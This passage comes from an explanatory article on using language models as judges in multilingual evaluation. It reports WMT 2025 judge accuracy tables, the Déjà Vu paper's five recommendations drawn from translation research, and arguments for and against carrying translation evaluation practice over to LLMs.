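Coverage measures missing content, which the error schemes for summaries had mostly left out. The LLM judges received the same instructions as the human raters. The task received no valid entries, so the organisers tested well-known models themselves.

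They borrowed their statistics from translation: pairwise accuracy for ranking whole models, and acc_eq for comparing outputs from the same prompt.

| Judge | Open answers: ranking models | Open answers: single outputs | Summaries: ranking models | Summaries: single outputs | Summaries: single outputs, faithfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
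| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The large judges ranked models almost as people did, but their verdicts on single outputs were much less reliable. Random errors average out over many outputs, as they do in translation evaluation, but the choice of models also made ranking easier. For open answers, people's average ratings ranged from 5.87 to 6.13 for the ten best models and from 4.27 to 5.70 for the other six. Half of the 120 possible pairs match one of the ten against one of the six, and a judge can order those pairs correctly just by recognising the weak models.

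GPT-4.1's result for faithfulness should also be read with caution. It had the best score for single outputs, but it gave a perfect 7 on every criterion to almost everything that several of the models wrote. Because acc_eq rewards a judge for tying two outputs that people also tied, a judge that gives top marks can earn credit without detecting any differences. The same statistic had inflated the scores of metrics with missing information at WMT. Kocmi and colleagues suspected that the judges' success at ranking models might also depend on irrelevant properties of the text.

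These judges from 2025 could help someone choose between two models, but they were a poor basis for deciding whether a particular summary was safe to send out.

The next year's task, WMT26's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026), tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on answering questions about a document, summarising texts across languages and answering open questions. Machine Translate gives the subtitle of the organisers' findings as "Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots". The organisers planned to use human ratings as well as automatic scores, but listed no separate task for judges. Researchers could still use the ratings to test judges if the organisers release them, as they did in 2025.

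### Five recommendations from translation research

*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to carry over translation practice. The paper argues that developers of multilingual language models are running into problems that translation researchers have already met, and it illustrates each of its five recommendations with an experiment. Most of the experiments use GPT-4o as the judge and compare two models by one's lead over the other, the share of prompts it wins minus the share it loses.

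| Recommendation | What the experiment found |
|---|---|
| Prefer prompts written in the target language; if they are translations, measure and report their quality | Translating prompts into another language and back increased Aya Expanse 8B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 0.18 to between 0.20 and 0.32 |
| Test whether differences are statistically significant and large enough to matter | A few prompts separated two models in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese |
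| Report results for each language and task as well as averages | The model that came second on average came first on one of the two tasks |
| Examine where the models differ | Qwen2.5 7B lost to Aya Expanse 8B overall but won on mathematics and puzzles |
| Publish the exact prompts, outputs, scores, code and versions | Rewording an instruction changed which of three models scored highest on German questions |

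The first result resembles the objection to Microsoft's use of translated source texts to support its claim of human parity. The largest increase also came with translations by Aya Expanse 32B, a bigger model from the same family as the one that benefited.

Kreutzer and colleagues' own work shows why the last recommendation is needed. They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1.0 for both models, and noticed afterwards that this hurt Qwen. In Japanese, Aya won 70.8% of the comparisons at that setting and Qwen won 28.2%. At a temperature of 0, Qwen won 54.8% and Aya won 44.8%. Without knowing the temperature, a reader could not have told which result to expect.

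They also looked at what testing the judges would require. The necessary human judgments are scarce, and the main public source is Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two answers and choose the better one. On 200 comparisons in each of 18 languages, the best of four judges had an average agreement with users of only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o and Command A each came first in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya Expanse 32B in one.

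Low agreement may reflect the users as much as the judges. Like WMT's old rankings, an Arena vote records a preference without the reason for it. Votes are also becoming less informative, with ties across the six most common languages rising from 29% of comparisons in 2023 to 40% in 2024.

There are some signs that others are following this advice. The organizers of WMT's 2025 instruction task had native speakers edit the open questions, tested LLM judges with statistics from machine translation research, and released the outputs and human ratings. But Kreutzer and several of the same co-authors helped run the task, so it is weak evidence of practice elsewhere. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, is more independent evidence. It compares MQM-style error marks from language models and XCOMET with experts' marks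 on translated test questions, and examines how far translation errors explain models' lower accuracy on those questions.

### The case against copying translation

Expert labels are expensive, and language models do far more kinds of work than translation systems. WMT's 2025 budget covered only 18 rated summaries per model in each language, though the organisers had 350 prompts for each. A company checking legal advice, medical summaries and travel tips would need different experts for each.

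Open tasks also have many acceptable answers. Two good articles about a new shopping centre may have no details in common, and two raters can disagree about which is better without either being wrong. Kreutzer and colleagues accept that translation has clearer criteria, so not every method will transfer equally well. They expect the difference to shrink as tests move towards fields such as mathematics and coding. That is true of the tests, but there is less need for a judge where a program can check the answer. The difficulty remains for advice, explanation and other writing that people have to read and assess.

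A more serious objection is that agreement with raters is a bad target if the raters can't see the error. WMT's raters of multilingual summaries knew English and the language of the summary, but not necessarily the languages of all the reviews being summarized. They read reviews in other languages in English translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the originals available on request. If Gemini had turned "not bad" into "bad", they would have seen a faithful summary as wrong and might have accepted an unfaithful one. A judge that read the originals correctly would then lose points for disagreeing with them. When an answer has no source to check it against, the rater is in the same position as Chatbot Arena's users, who may have asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

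Planting known errors in correct texts, as translation researchers do to test metrics, avoids this problem because nobody has to find the errors. But planted errors, like the artificial training data that Goyal and Durrett examined, may not resemble those that models make. A detector that passes such a test should still be checked against some expert labels on real outputs, though perhaps far fewer than in a full annotation campaign.

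The objections about cost and raters don't apply to the cheapest part of the practice, Janiak and colleagues' length baseline, which needs no experts, no second model and no agreement about what makes a good answer. Anyone who publishes a new detector can run the baseline on the labels they already have. If the detector doesn't clearly beat a word count, they have not yet shown that it detects fabrication.
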